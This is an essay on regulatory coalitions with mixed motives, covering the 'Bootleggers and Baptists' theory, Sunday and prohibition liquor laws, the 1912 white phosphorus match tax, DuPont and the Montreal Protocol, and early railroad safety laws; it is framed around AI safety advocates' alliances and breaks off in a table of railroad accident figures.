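# Whose goals are served when groups with different motives win regulation together

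## How unlike groups come to back the same rule, and how to tell whom it served

Laws that restrict a product or technology often pass because groups with little in common want the same rule. A union may want limits on a machine to protect jobs, a safety group may want them to prevent injuries, and a company may want them because it sells a substitute. Groups that back the same rule for different reasons form a mixed-motive coalition, whether or not they have a formal agreement. Because their goals differ, one group can get what it wanted from the rule while another gets almost nothing.

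AI safety advocates, the groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, now face this problem. They have campaigned alongside performers' unions, rights holders, privacy groups and child-safety groups, whose main concerns are different. Older coalitions give some idea of what safety advocates can expect. Economists have mostly discussed those coalitions through a story about Sunday alcohol sales.

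### The Sunday story

Bruce Yandle, an economist at Clemson University, joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics. As he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many already knew quite a bit, and industry representatives sometimes feared that the reviewers would get rid of costly rules. He returned to Clemson unable to explain this.

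His eventual explanation starts from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think it is wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since a flat closing rule is easy to administer. Economists have used "Bootleggers and Baptists" ever since for a coalition in which one side profits from a rule and the other makes a moral case for it.

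Politicians like such coalitions because they need both money and a reason they can give in public. Yandle's follow-up article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), described how a politician can let voters feel good about endorsing a shared value while collecting the support of grateful bootleggers. It also made explicit a point the 1983 article had left out, that bootleggers back a ban on Sunday *sales* because they want less competition. Baptists might also back a ban on Sunday *drinking*, but bootleggers would not, because they don't want people to drink less. The two groups agree on the principle but differ over the details, and Yandle thought the details usually won the bootleggers over. In his prize example from the 1970s, the important detail was that new coal-fired power plants had to install scrubbers whether or not they burned dirty coal.

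Yandle thought rules with this double backing were durable for two reasons. A regulation is the product of a hard-won political bargain, so anyone who tries to undo it must fight both groups at once. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. But the 1983 article also lists things that can break the bargain, including new technology, population shifts and new information about a rule's costs, and it ends by noting that saloons still exist and are usually open on Sundays too.

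### Did actual bootleggers lobby?

The evidence that bootleggers supported the Sunday laws is hearsay. Yandle told the story in a few lines and cited no bill, hearing or payment. Richard McKenzie, who taught with him at Clemson, reread the article decades later and was disappointed by how little history it contained. In a tribute printed in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), McKenzie traced the idea to Yandle's time as a young man in Georgia, where he heard people say that bootleggers in the woods supported the churches' campaigns. Yandle later wrote a book on the theory with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith. Art Carden, reviewing it for the Independent Institute, stressed that the two claim only that real Baptists and bootleggers supported the same laws, not that they worked together.

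The evidence from Oklahoma is firmer, though it concerns statewide prohibition, not Sunday closing. The state stayed dry until 1959. Before repeal, TIME's *Oklahoma Systematized Hypocrisy* attributed the defeat of six repeal referendums as much to the bootleggers' efforts as to those of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, but it didn't describe what the bootleggers did. TIME's *Oklahoma's Nugget Head* reported that bootleggers, who took in an estimated $100 million in 1957, shared their profits with sheriffs and other officials who might otherwise have made trouble. Bribing officials not to enforce a law is different from lobbying for one, though the bribes served the same business.

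The best records concern legal sellers. In *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight* (2020), Jeremy Horpedahl, an economist at the University of Central Arkansas, counted 21 countywide attempts to legalize alcohol sales in the state's dry counties. Since 1993, a petition to do so has needed signatures from 38 percent of registered voters to reach the ballot. Ten attempts reached the ballot and all ten passed, so opponents had to win at the petition stage. Liquor stores in neighboring wet counties usually paid for the opposition. Churches and religious groups supplied spokesmen and newsletters, and one pastor announced that his church would post the names of everyone who signed. Open alliances were rare, but in the city of Jacksonville a pastor who had failed to raise money from local churches joined forces with nearby liquor stores and told a newspaper so. These cases show licensed sellers with a stake in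 a ban paying to keep it while churches argued for it.

### Is it only a slogan?

Almost every law makes somebody richer, and almost every law has a public justification. Once a law has passed, an analyst who looks for a bootlegger and a Baptist behind it will therefore nearly always find them. Yandle himself applied the labels broadly. In his 1999 article he wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and he cast the US secretary of agriculture as a Baptist for praising ethanol and the European Union as a bootlegger for its stance on carbon trading. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, called the pattern universal and extended it to companies that resist deregulation. Even people sympathetic to the idea disagree about who fills which role. Smith and Yandle described the 2008 bank bailout as a bootlegger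 without a Baptist, but Carden proposed in a review that worried retirees had been the Baptists, based on one talk to a senior citizens' group.

The theory also has a political use. Most of its champions already distrust regulation, and the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* uses it to argue generally that governments could expand freedom simply by doing less. But the fact that someone profited from a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule worked, since a company can make a fortune from a safety device that also saves lives.

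Yandle gave a testable version of the theory in 1999, when he wrote that neither moral appeals nor campaign money can win regulation alone. A law that passed with only one of them would count against that claim. Dwight Lee, another economist and a friend of Yandle's, offered such a case in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, which discusses laws against "price gouging" after natural disasters. Local merchants do not clearly gain from these laws, which discourage the outside competitors that high prices would attract but also hold down the merchants' own prices. No organized moral group has to campaign for the laws either, because politicians already know that voters detest gougers. The claim that a rule needs both partners is therefore false as a general law. The Arkansas elections do fit the more modest claim that two such partners together often succeed where either would fail alone.

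### Small groups, large stakes

Neither version explains why one partner should gain more from the rule than the other. The usual answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year to five firms and costs a million consumers the same sum. Each firm would gain $2 million a year and will pay for a lawyer, while a consumer who would lose $10 will not even write a letter. Consumers also face the free-rider problem, because each would benefit from the rule's defeat without having helped to bring it about.

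The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that members of a small group can coordinate easily, and that none of them can quietly drop out, because the effort would collapse and the others would drop out too. Members with similar interests also agree on a common position more easily. But he noted that an industry of 10,000 members can raise as much by collecting $1 from each as a ten-member industry raises by collecting $1,000 from each, and the larger industry has more votes. Farmers and union workers have also won plenty of protection, though neither group is small.

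George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, claimed in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He treated the government's coercive power as a product, subject to supply and demand, that goes to the groups that value it most and can organize to get it. One of Posner's examples is the first Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which railroads supported because it was directed against the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels. But other groups supported the law too, so the episode does not prove that the railroads' influence produced it. Posner also complained that Stigler's theory was so flexible that it could fit almost any observation. Yandle called his own idea a footnote to Stigler, an account of how public-interest arguments come to serve private interests.

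Olson's reasoning suggests a way to tell the partners apart without relying on their motives. The *organized partner* is the coalition member with the more concentrated stake and greater means to shape how a rule is drafted and follow its enforcement. The *less organized partner* has fewer such means. To compare them, one can check each group's money, members, legal staff, and presence after the vote, meaning people who attend the agency's hearings, report violations and return when someone proposes a change. The moral side is often the less organized partner. Lee thought "Baptist" groups were less able to influence the details of legislation. But a small company allied with a large union, or a union allied with a large industry, can also be the less organized partner.

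The measures can also conflict, as they did in Sharp County, Arkansas, where a legalization petition circulated in 2008. *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, Horpedahl's longer account for the Cato Institute, reports that a church-backed committee raised a little over $18,000, while a committee financed by liquor stores and distributors raised just over $56,000. The churches had less money but more members and better public standing. Both committees went to court, so they differed less in legal means than in budget. When the issue returned in 2012, the churches organized again, but the liquor sellers did not. In a case like this, it is better to report the split than to force a label, and to ask whether each partner got what it wanted.

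### Why the weaker partner may accept a poor rule

An invented example shows how a coalition can hold together on bad terms. Smoke-alarm makers and a parents' group both want a law requiring landlords to install alarms. The makers are the organized partner. The law passes only if both groups support it, and there are three drafts. The industry draft requires the makers' patented sensor and includes no inspections. The middle draft allows any certified alarm and funds some inspections. The campaign draft requires yearly inspections and obliges the makers to sell at cost. The numbers represent how much each side values each outcome.

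| Draft | Makers | Parents | What the makers do if landlords offer them 6 to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry draft | 8 | 1 | Stay, since 8 is more than 6 |
| Middle draft | 5 | 5 | Leave, since 5 is less than 6 |
| Campaign draft | 1 | 8 | Leave, since 1 is less than 6 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | |

Without interference, both groups prefer any of the three drafts to no rule, and they might settle on the middle one. Suppose the landlords, who oppose any law, offer the makers a private purchasing contract worth 6 if they drop the bill. This is a *side offer*, a concession to one coalition member to get it to drop the common demand. Under the middle or the campaign draft, the makers take the contract, the bill dies and the parents get 0. Only the industry draft keeps the coalition together. If the parents see the offer coming, they accept the industry draft, because it gives them 1 rather than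 0. No one has tricked them, and the makers don't even need to threaten to leave, because everyone can see that they could.

Suppose instead that the partners can bind themselves to stay by agreeing to a penalty for leaving. The penalty only has to exceed what a partner would gain by leaving. Under the middle draft the makers would gain 1 (6 instead of 5), so any penalty above 1 would keep them in. Under the campaign draft the penalty would have to be above 5. Binding makes both drafts possible again but guarantees neither, since the partners still have to bargain over which one to support.

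The parents' leverage depends on when they ask the makers to pledge to the middle draft. Makers who already have the landlords' offer will refuse. But the landlords pay only because a live bill threatens them, and without the parents there is no live bill. If the parents insist on a pledge before they start campaigning, the makers must choose between 5 if they sign and 0 if they don't, so they should sign. A less organized partner that lends its name before negotiating gives up this leverage.

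The example also assumes that the landlords approach only the makers. The industry draft leaves the parents with so little that an offer of 2 would tempt them away. If the landlords could offer 4 to either partner, the industry and campaign drafts would each lose a partner, and only the middle draft would keep both. An organized partner that fears such an approach therefore has a selfish reason to share. Real partners have no table of payoffs and may misjudge what an ally will accept.

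### The three tests

To find out which kind of bargain a partner struck, one needs to know its goals from before the vote. Stigler's followers would instead infer goals from results. Shughart (2021) quotes his teaching that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." That may be a useful corrective to official speeches, but it cannot show whether a coalition disappointed one of its members, because it treats whatever happened as what the law's real backers intended. Statements made before passage are also imperfect, since groups ask for more than they expect to get and sometimes keep their main motive quiet. But they at least record a goal before anyone knows the outcome.

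One can compare those statements with the rule's text, its enforcement and its results. The text shows whether the rule includes what the partner asked for, and with what exceptions and deadlines. Enforcement means inspectors, budgets and cases brought. Results are the measured change in whatever the partner said it cared about.

Oklahoma's drys got the legal text they wanted, but not the enforcement or the results. Prohibition was in force from statehood in 1907, and when voters rejected repeal for the fifth time, TIME's *Oklahoma Damp Dry* described the churchgoing United Drys as fiercely proud of living in a prohibition state. But according to TIME, Tulsa assigned three officers to a trade of 30,000 cases a month, and a historian told KGOU (2016), an Oklahoma public radio station, that local law enforcement protected many of the bootleggers. Customers could choose among 400 varieties of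 liquor, and sellers' flyers promised delivery in 15 minutes. The bootleggers got what they needed on all three counts: a ban on legal competitors, officers who left them alone, and steady sales.

Then a new governor, J. Howard Edmondson, set out to enforce the law. The Oklahoma Historical Society describes raids on established businesses across the state, followed by repeal on April 7, 1959. Holloway's *Oklahoma Corruption* counts this as the seventh vote on the question. The historian Dwyer argues that the raids turned many people who had voted for prohibition but kept drinking, including some bootleggers, against it. This does not fit well with Yandle's picture of Baptists whose vigilance protects the bootleggers' gains, because in Oklahoma the arrangement lasted as long as enforcement was lax.

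The results test needs a measure that fits the partner's aim. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites a 2011 study by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel, who found that fatal car accidents changed little in states that repealed their Sunday sales bans. This finding weakens the case for the bans as a road safety measure, but it is little evidence of whether they kept people sober on the Sabbath, which is what the Baptists in Yandle's story wanted.

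Clearly passing all three tests doesn't show what would have happened without the coalition. The partner might have won the same rule alone, or a better one a few years later with other allies. A failure is just as hard to interpret, since the parents who got 1 in the invented example did better than they would have with no law.

Sharp County is about as close to a natural comparison as one can hope for. In 2008, when liquor stores and churches both funded the opposition to alcohol sales, the two committees spent 94.5 percent of their combined budgets on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court kept the question off the ballot. In 2012 the churches fought alone with about $11,000, and the county voted to allow alcohol sales. The stores' absence may not explain the whole difference, because the churches also changed their tactics, spending over three-quarters of their money on advertising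 and none on lawyers. Horpedahl could not find out why the stores stayed away. If they expected to lose, their absence was partly a result of the likely defeat and not its cause. Statistical research on many coalitions can average out such accidents, but only with cruder measures of what each partner wanted. For a single law, the better evidence is usually in the drafts that failed before the coalition formed and in any side offers that its opponents are known to have made.

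## Matches in 1912 and CFCs in 1987, where a company sold the safer substitute

The bootleggers in Yandle's story made money only if people kept drinking on Sundays, but a company that sells a safer replacement for a dangerous product gains new business only if customers give up the dangerous one. Companies like this supported two well-known rules. In 1912 Congress taxed poisonous matches out of the American market with the help of the Diamond Match Company. DuPont eventually supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

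### Phossy jaw

In 1900 an ordinary American match would light on any rough surface because its head contained white phosphorus. The workers who mixed the paste, dipped the sticks and packed the matches breathed phosphorus fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their hands. Doctors thought the poison usually entered through decayed teeth. The victim's gums swelled, the teeth fell out, and the jawbone slowly rotted into pus, which sometimes broke through the neck. Surgeons often had to remove the whole jaw. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw.

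Many people believed that phossy jaw occurred only in Europe. Alice Hamilton, a physician who lived at the Chicago settlement house Hull House, recalled medical men insisting that American factories were too clean for it. She credited John Andrews with proving them wrong, in a recollection reprinted in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017).

Andrews was secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, which reform-minded academic economists had founded in 1906. Agents of the federal Bureau of Labor had found 16 cases of the disease while studying the employment of women and children, and in 1909 the bureau and the association began working together. Their investigation covered 15 of the country's 16 match factories, which employed 3,591 people. Andrews (1910) reported in *Bulletin of the Bureau of Labor No. 86* that 65 percent of these people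 worked where phosphorus could poison them, including 95 percent of the women and 83 percent of the children under 16. He visited the homes of workers from just three factories and found 82 cases. The total soon passed 100, and a later government study, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward 1926), put it at more than 150, four of them fatal. Even that was probably too low, since workers feared losing their jobs if they talked and victims often left without telling their friends why.

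The French state had a monopoly on matches, and compensation for poisoned workers was using up the profits, so it had its experts look for a substitute for white phosphorus. They found phosphorus sesquisulfide, which made matches that could also be struck anywhere but didn't poison anyone, and France banned white phosphorus in 1897. In the United States, Diamond owned the patent on using this compound in matches.

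One American company, which Andrews did not name, had sold thousands of boxes of nonpoisonous matches a few years earlier. It stopped because they cost slightly more and customers didn't know the poisonous ones were dangerous. Its president put the extra cost at less than 5 percent. The industry's output was worth about $5.6 million in 1905, so switching every factory would have cost less than $300,000 a year. But a firm that switched alone would have had to compete with rivals still making the cheaper matches.

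### How Diamond gave up its patent

According to David Moss's *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (1994), the main history of the campaign, nearly everyone concerned supported abolishing white phosphorus matches, but no state wanted to act first and drive its factories into other states. Under the constitutional law of the time, Congress could not regulate manufacturing within a state, but it could tax, and in 1904 the Supreme Court had upheld a heavy federal tax on artificially colored margarine. The association therefore drafted a bill to tax the matches out of existence. Representative John Esch of Wisconsin introduced it in 1910 and later told the House that the reformers had written it.

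Henry Farnam, a Yale economist and a leader of the association, wrote in a letter that Diamond began to cooperate only after the reformers had documented cases among its workers that it had previously denied. Its dentist had apparently overlooked cases to keep the job. This fits Andrews's report, in which the dentist of the country's principal match company claimed that there had been no bad cases there for four years.

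Diamond offered in writing to let its competitors use the compound on equal terms, provided that the law prohibited white phosphorus. The offer also served Diamond's own interests, because its patent was worth little while the poisonous match was legal and cheaper. Once the law had removed that match, any competitor that wanted to keep making strike-anywhere matches would probably have needed a license from Diamond. The licensing agreement also set exact rules for how competitors packed their matches, ostensibly for safety. A House committee asked a spokesman for the independent manufacturers whether they had signed because the deal was good business or because they had to. He answered, "Through fear of impending legislation."

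Diamond improved the terms of the agreement on December 22, 1910, six days after the committee's first hearing, and then assigned the patent to trustees. The trustees asked President Taft to call on the company to give up the patent, and the commissioner of patents canceled it in January 1911. This sequence suggests a bargain, although Ward, writing in 1926, described Diamond as having acted generously. A bill that made every other match company pay Diamond was easy to attack, so Diamond had to choose between its royalties and the law. The reformers had asked for the concession while Diamond still needed their bill, which is when the parents in the smoke-alarm example had the most leverage.

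That Congress ended without passing the tax. William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsored the bill in the next Congress. It passed the House by 162 votes to 31 on March 28, 1912, according to the roll-call database Voteview. It became law on April 9.

### Two cents per hundred

*An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (U.S. Congress, 1912), usually called the Esch-Hughes Act, set a tax of two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches then sold for about five cents, so the tax on a box was 10 to 20 cents, two to four times its price. The Act also barred imports from January 1913 and exports after January 1914. The tax took effect in July 1913, but manufacturers had until 1915 to sell their stock.

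The reformers wrote much of the law's text themselves, and it gave them what they wanted. It was enforced by the tax authorities, who already knew how to police a stamped product. Manufacturers of white phosphorus matches had to register, post a bond of at least $1,000 and put a canceled stamp on every package, and anyone who defrauded the government of the tax could lose the factory. Manufacturers had little reason to cheat because the legal match cost only slightly more to make. American factories stopped making white phosphorus matches when the tax began.

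The results were good for match workers. Ward wrote that by the 1920s phossy jaw had seemed to be a thing of the past. Then it appeared among workers who made fireworks, which the Act did not cover. Three factories used white phosphorus to make a small toy sold under names like "spit devil". Ward found 14 definite cases among their workers, two of them fatal, though only 71 people were working with phosphorus at the time of the study. One girl who lost a large part of her jaw settled out of court for $16,500. The manufacturers faced the same problem as the match companies before them. One told the bureau that it wanted to stop using white phosphorus but would wait until its competitors did.

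Diamond's gains are less clear. It gave up the royalties, but it could now sell a safe match without being undercut, and it was rid of a scandal over its own workers. Smaller firms got the compound free but had to accept slightly higher costs. The Act can't be blamed for the industry's high concentration, because the number of factories had already fallen from 75 in 1870 to 16 in 1909. A consent decree obtained by the U.S. Department of Justice (1946) barred match companies from fixing prices and dividing up markets, but no evidence connects those practices with the tax.

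Some historians, notably Gabriel Kolko and James Weinstein, have argued that business leaders controlled the reforms of this period. Moss argues more weakly that business leaders were important but depended on reformers to start and sustain the campaigns. The match campaign supports Moss's view. Diamond had far more money and a more concentrated stake, so by most measures it was the organized partner, but the reformers controlled the evidence and the drafting. The workers were the weakest group in the coalition. Many were girls who stayed only a short time, and what protection they got came from economists who took up their case.

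### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable chemicals that do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃), which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

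Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next decade it maintained that the evidence fell short. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. Around 1980 DuPont wound down its research on substitutes because it saw no market for them at the prices it would have to charge. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, a year before governments signed the treaty in Montreal.

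Accounts differ on whether the substitutes explain this change. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont followed its commercial interest. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, promising alternatives had already been identified, and a treaty would open a more profitable market for the few companies able to make them. A popular version goes further, claiming that DuPont supported the treaty because it had a substitute ready to sell.

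The popular version is hard to reconcile with what DuPont did. In 1986 the main replacements were still years from the market. DuPont also had another reason to want a treaty. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to regulate CFCs, and an American rule would have restricted DuPont but not its European competitors. In March 1988, after the treaty was signed, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in emissions. A company hoping to sell the replacements as soon as possible would have had little reason to say this. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

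The prospect of selling substitutes probably made limits on CFCs tolerable for DuPont, and once it began investing in substitutes, it had a reason to want CFCs off the market. This doesn't explain the timing of the 1988 decision, which the new evidence explains better.

### Reviews that tightened the limits

Environmental groups wanted an end to CFCs. The original 1987 treaty was a compromise that required only a 50 percent cut in industrial countries by the end of the 1990s, which would have let chlorine keep building up in the stratosphere.

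But the treaty required its members to reassess the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using the latest scientific, technical and economic information. Members could also tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list without ratifying the treaty again. If they could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority could bind everyone. Adding a new chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries up to 1996. Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), stresses that the first limits set off a search for alternatives that succeeded much faster than experts had predicted, and that the technical panels reported this to the negotiators. At each review the members could ask for deeper cuts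 because they knew the previous ones had been affordable.

A review schedule helps protect a less organized partner, which then does not have to win everything in the first vote or find a new crisis each time it wants an improvement. The match tax had no review schedule. The gap for fireworks became known because the Bureau of Labor Statistics decided to investigate in 1925, 13 years after the Act.

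Reviews depend on measurements. In 2018 scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The episode showed that air samples could expose a large violation of the ban. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

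The results so far are encouraging. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. The full 2026 assessment is due on December 31, according to NOAA's timetable.

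The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide to recovery than the ozone loss in any single year. That amount peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. This decline is slow and has little effect on yearly swings in ozone loss (Steinbrecht 2026). WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. Weather caused a greater loss the next year, but NOAA (2026) still considered the long-term recovery on track.

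### The substitutes did harm of their own

The first replacements for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HCFCs still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone, since most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone. Both trap heat, and some HFCs warm the atmosphere thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide does, as Wang (2026) noted in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

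The treaty still slowed global warming by ending the production of CFCs. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, and the main ones trap considerably more heat per ton than the HFC that replaced them in most refrigerators and cars. But demand for cooling kept growing, and the companies now selling HFCs had no commercial reason to worry about that growth. The conflict was sharper with HCFCs, which were also harmful. The same companies that had helped to get rid of CFCs had built new plants to make HCFCs, and they lobbied for long phaseout periods so that they could recover their money.

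Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009. HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so the regular reviews could not add them without an amendment, which the members agreed to in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. It requires most industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 percent by 2045. The WMO counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, supported the amendment, as did its competitor Honeywell. Both were selling newer refrigerants that warm the climate far less.

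DuPont's interest in replacing CFCs therefore served the people who wanted to protect the ozone layer. It helped them in the treaty's text, once the reviews had tightened it, and in enforcement and results. It did nothing for people worried about the warming from HFCs until the industry had another product to sell. A company with a substitute wants customers to stop buying the old product, but whether that ends the harm depends on what is in the new one. Diamond's compound happened to be harmless to match workers. Diamond had no stake in fireworks, and nobody in that business was selling a safe alternative.

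### Would cheap substitutes have been enough?

Perhaps these companies hardly mattered, because safer products were becoming cheap and manufacturers would have adopted them eventually. On this view, the rules only sped up a change already under way.

The history of matches counts against the strong form of this argument. An American company had already offered a safe match that cost less than 5 percent more to make, but the match failed. The same thing happened in Britain, where Fischer recounts that the Salvation Army's founder opened a factory in 1891 to make matches with nontoxic red phosphorus. British manufacturers kept using white phosphorus until a ban took effect in 1910. Match buyers didn't bear the risk to workers' jaws, so even a small difference in price was enough to keep the poison in use. In France, where the government both made the matches and compensated injured workers,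 the small difference didn't matter and the change came quickly.

CFCs give the argument somewhat more support. Sales of spray cans containing them fell sharply in the United States before the 1978 ban, partly because consumers were worried and partly because other propellants were cheaper. In refrigeration, however, the substitutes cost more, so DuPont had stopped developing them. Electronics companies found cleaning methods that saved them money, but most started looking only after they learned from the treaty that CFCs would be phased out, so some of the savings resulted from the rule.

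Low cost still helps explain a good deal, including why the match tax met so little opposition in the House and why so few manufacturers had a reason to evade it. Governments could also act without a company like Diamond on their side. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in the 1870s, two decades before the French discovery. Diamond's largest contribution to the American law was giving up its own patent, which had stood in the way. DuPont contributed more, because it had the laboratories and factories to make replacements on a large scale and because its support weakened the industry's opposition to a treaty. But it invested heavily in them only when it expected limits on CFCs, and the pressure for limits came from scientists, environmental groups and governments.

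## Railroad couplers and crew sizes, where unions allied with safety reformers

Unlike the girls who packed poisonous matches, who needed economists to campaign for them, railroad workers had national unions, called brotherhoods. Their members had a lot at stake in each rule, which by Olson's reasoning made the brotherhoods strong partners for safety reformers. Together they won rules on the equipment a train must carry and, later, on how many people must work on it. The main equipment rules clearly saved lives, but after more than a century of argument, nobody knows whether the crew rules did.

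### Link, pin and hand brake

Brakemen on American freight trains in the 1880s joined most cars by hand. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link on one car into a socket on the other, and dropped a pin through it. If his timing was off, the cars crushed his fingers or body. To slow the train, brakemen climbed onto the roofs of the moving cars and turned a wheel on each one to tighten its brakes. Some fell, and others hit low bridges.

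McDonald (1993) recalls in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost, and that makers of artificial limbs advertised to railroad workers. *Courting Risk*, a study of disabled railroaders, reports that 1,972 workers were killed and 20,028 injured in 1889. Trainmen, who worked on the moving trains, were at greatest risk. In 1893, one in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

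In 1889, 8.5 of every 1,000 American trainmen died on the job, twice the British rate. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, attributes the difference partly to long distances and light traffic, which led American companies to save money on track and signals. The law also made accidents cheap for employers, who could usually avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or was partly at fault, or that a colleague had caused the accident. Around 1900, only about half of the workers' deaths led to any compensation, and the average payment was half a year's wages.

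### Who campaigned for the Safety Appliance Act

Better equipment already existed. Ely Janney's automatic coupler locked when two cars came together, and George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. But fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers by 1888, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. Railroads constantly exchanged cars, so a company that bought automatic couplers gained little until its neighbors bought compatible ones, and the railroads waited for each other as the match companies had.

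Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, spent years trying to get railroads to adopt new safety equipment. American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* describes him in tears at a brake trial, where a fifty-car train going forty miles an hour stopped within five hundred feet. He drafted a state law requiring the equipment, but the railroads ignored it. Laws in Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states were no more effective.

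Accounts of the unions' part conflict. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen says its early brotherhood was the leading advocate for railroad safety. McDonald also writes that the unions strongly supported safety laws, but Invention & Technology calls them "surprisingly passive" about couplers. Aldrich credits a small group of regulators, workers and managers, and writes that the trainmen's unions campaigned for more such laws after 1900 because the first one had impressed them. The unions probably joined a campaign that others had started and became enthusiastic once it worked. They may have had a reason to hesitate, since a train with air brakes needed fewer brakemen.

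The railroads generally opposed safety laws in the 1880s, citing cost and disruption to their operations. But they also disliked conflicting state laws, and some came to prefer a single federal standard. The new equipment also made them more productive, so they had begun installing it before Congress acted. In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, began publishing accident statistics that made the danger hard to deny.

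### Seven years to comply

President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. It gave the railroads until January 1, 1898, to fit automatic couplers and to put air brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control each train without hand brakes. Each violation carried a fine of $100. The act also made it easier for workers hurt by illegal equipment to win in court, because a railroad could no longer argue that they had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

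At the railroads' request, the ICC used its authority to extend the deadline until August 1900. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) presents the delay as proof of the industry's overwhelming power. That seems too strong, since the railroads had to refit about a million cars and eventually did, but brakemen kept losing fingers in the meantime.

The Act also covered only equipment moving between states. Congress closed most of this gap in 1903 and required power brakes on half the cars in every train. It let the ICC raise that share, so, as with the ozone treaty, people who wanted a stricter standard did not need a new law each time. The commission raised it to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

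McDonald reprints yearly figures for trainmen killed and injured while coupling or uncoupling cars. The rates in the last two columns are these figures divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
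| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

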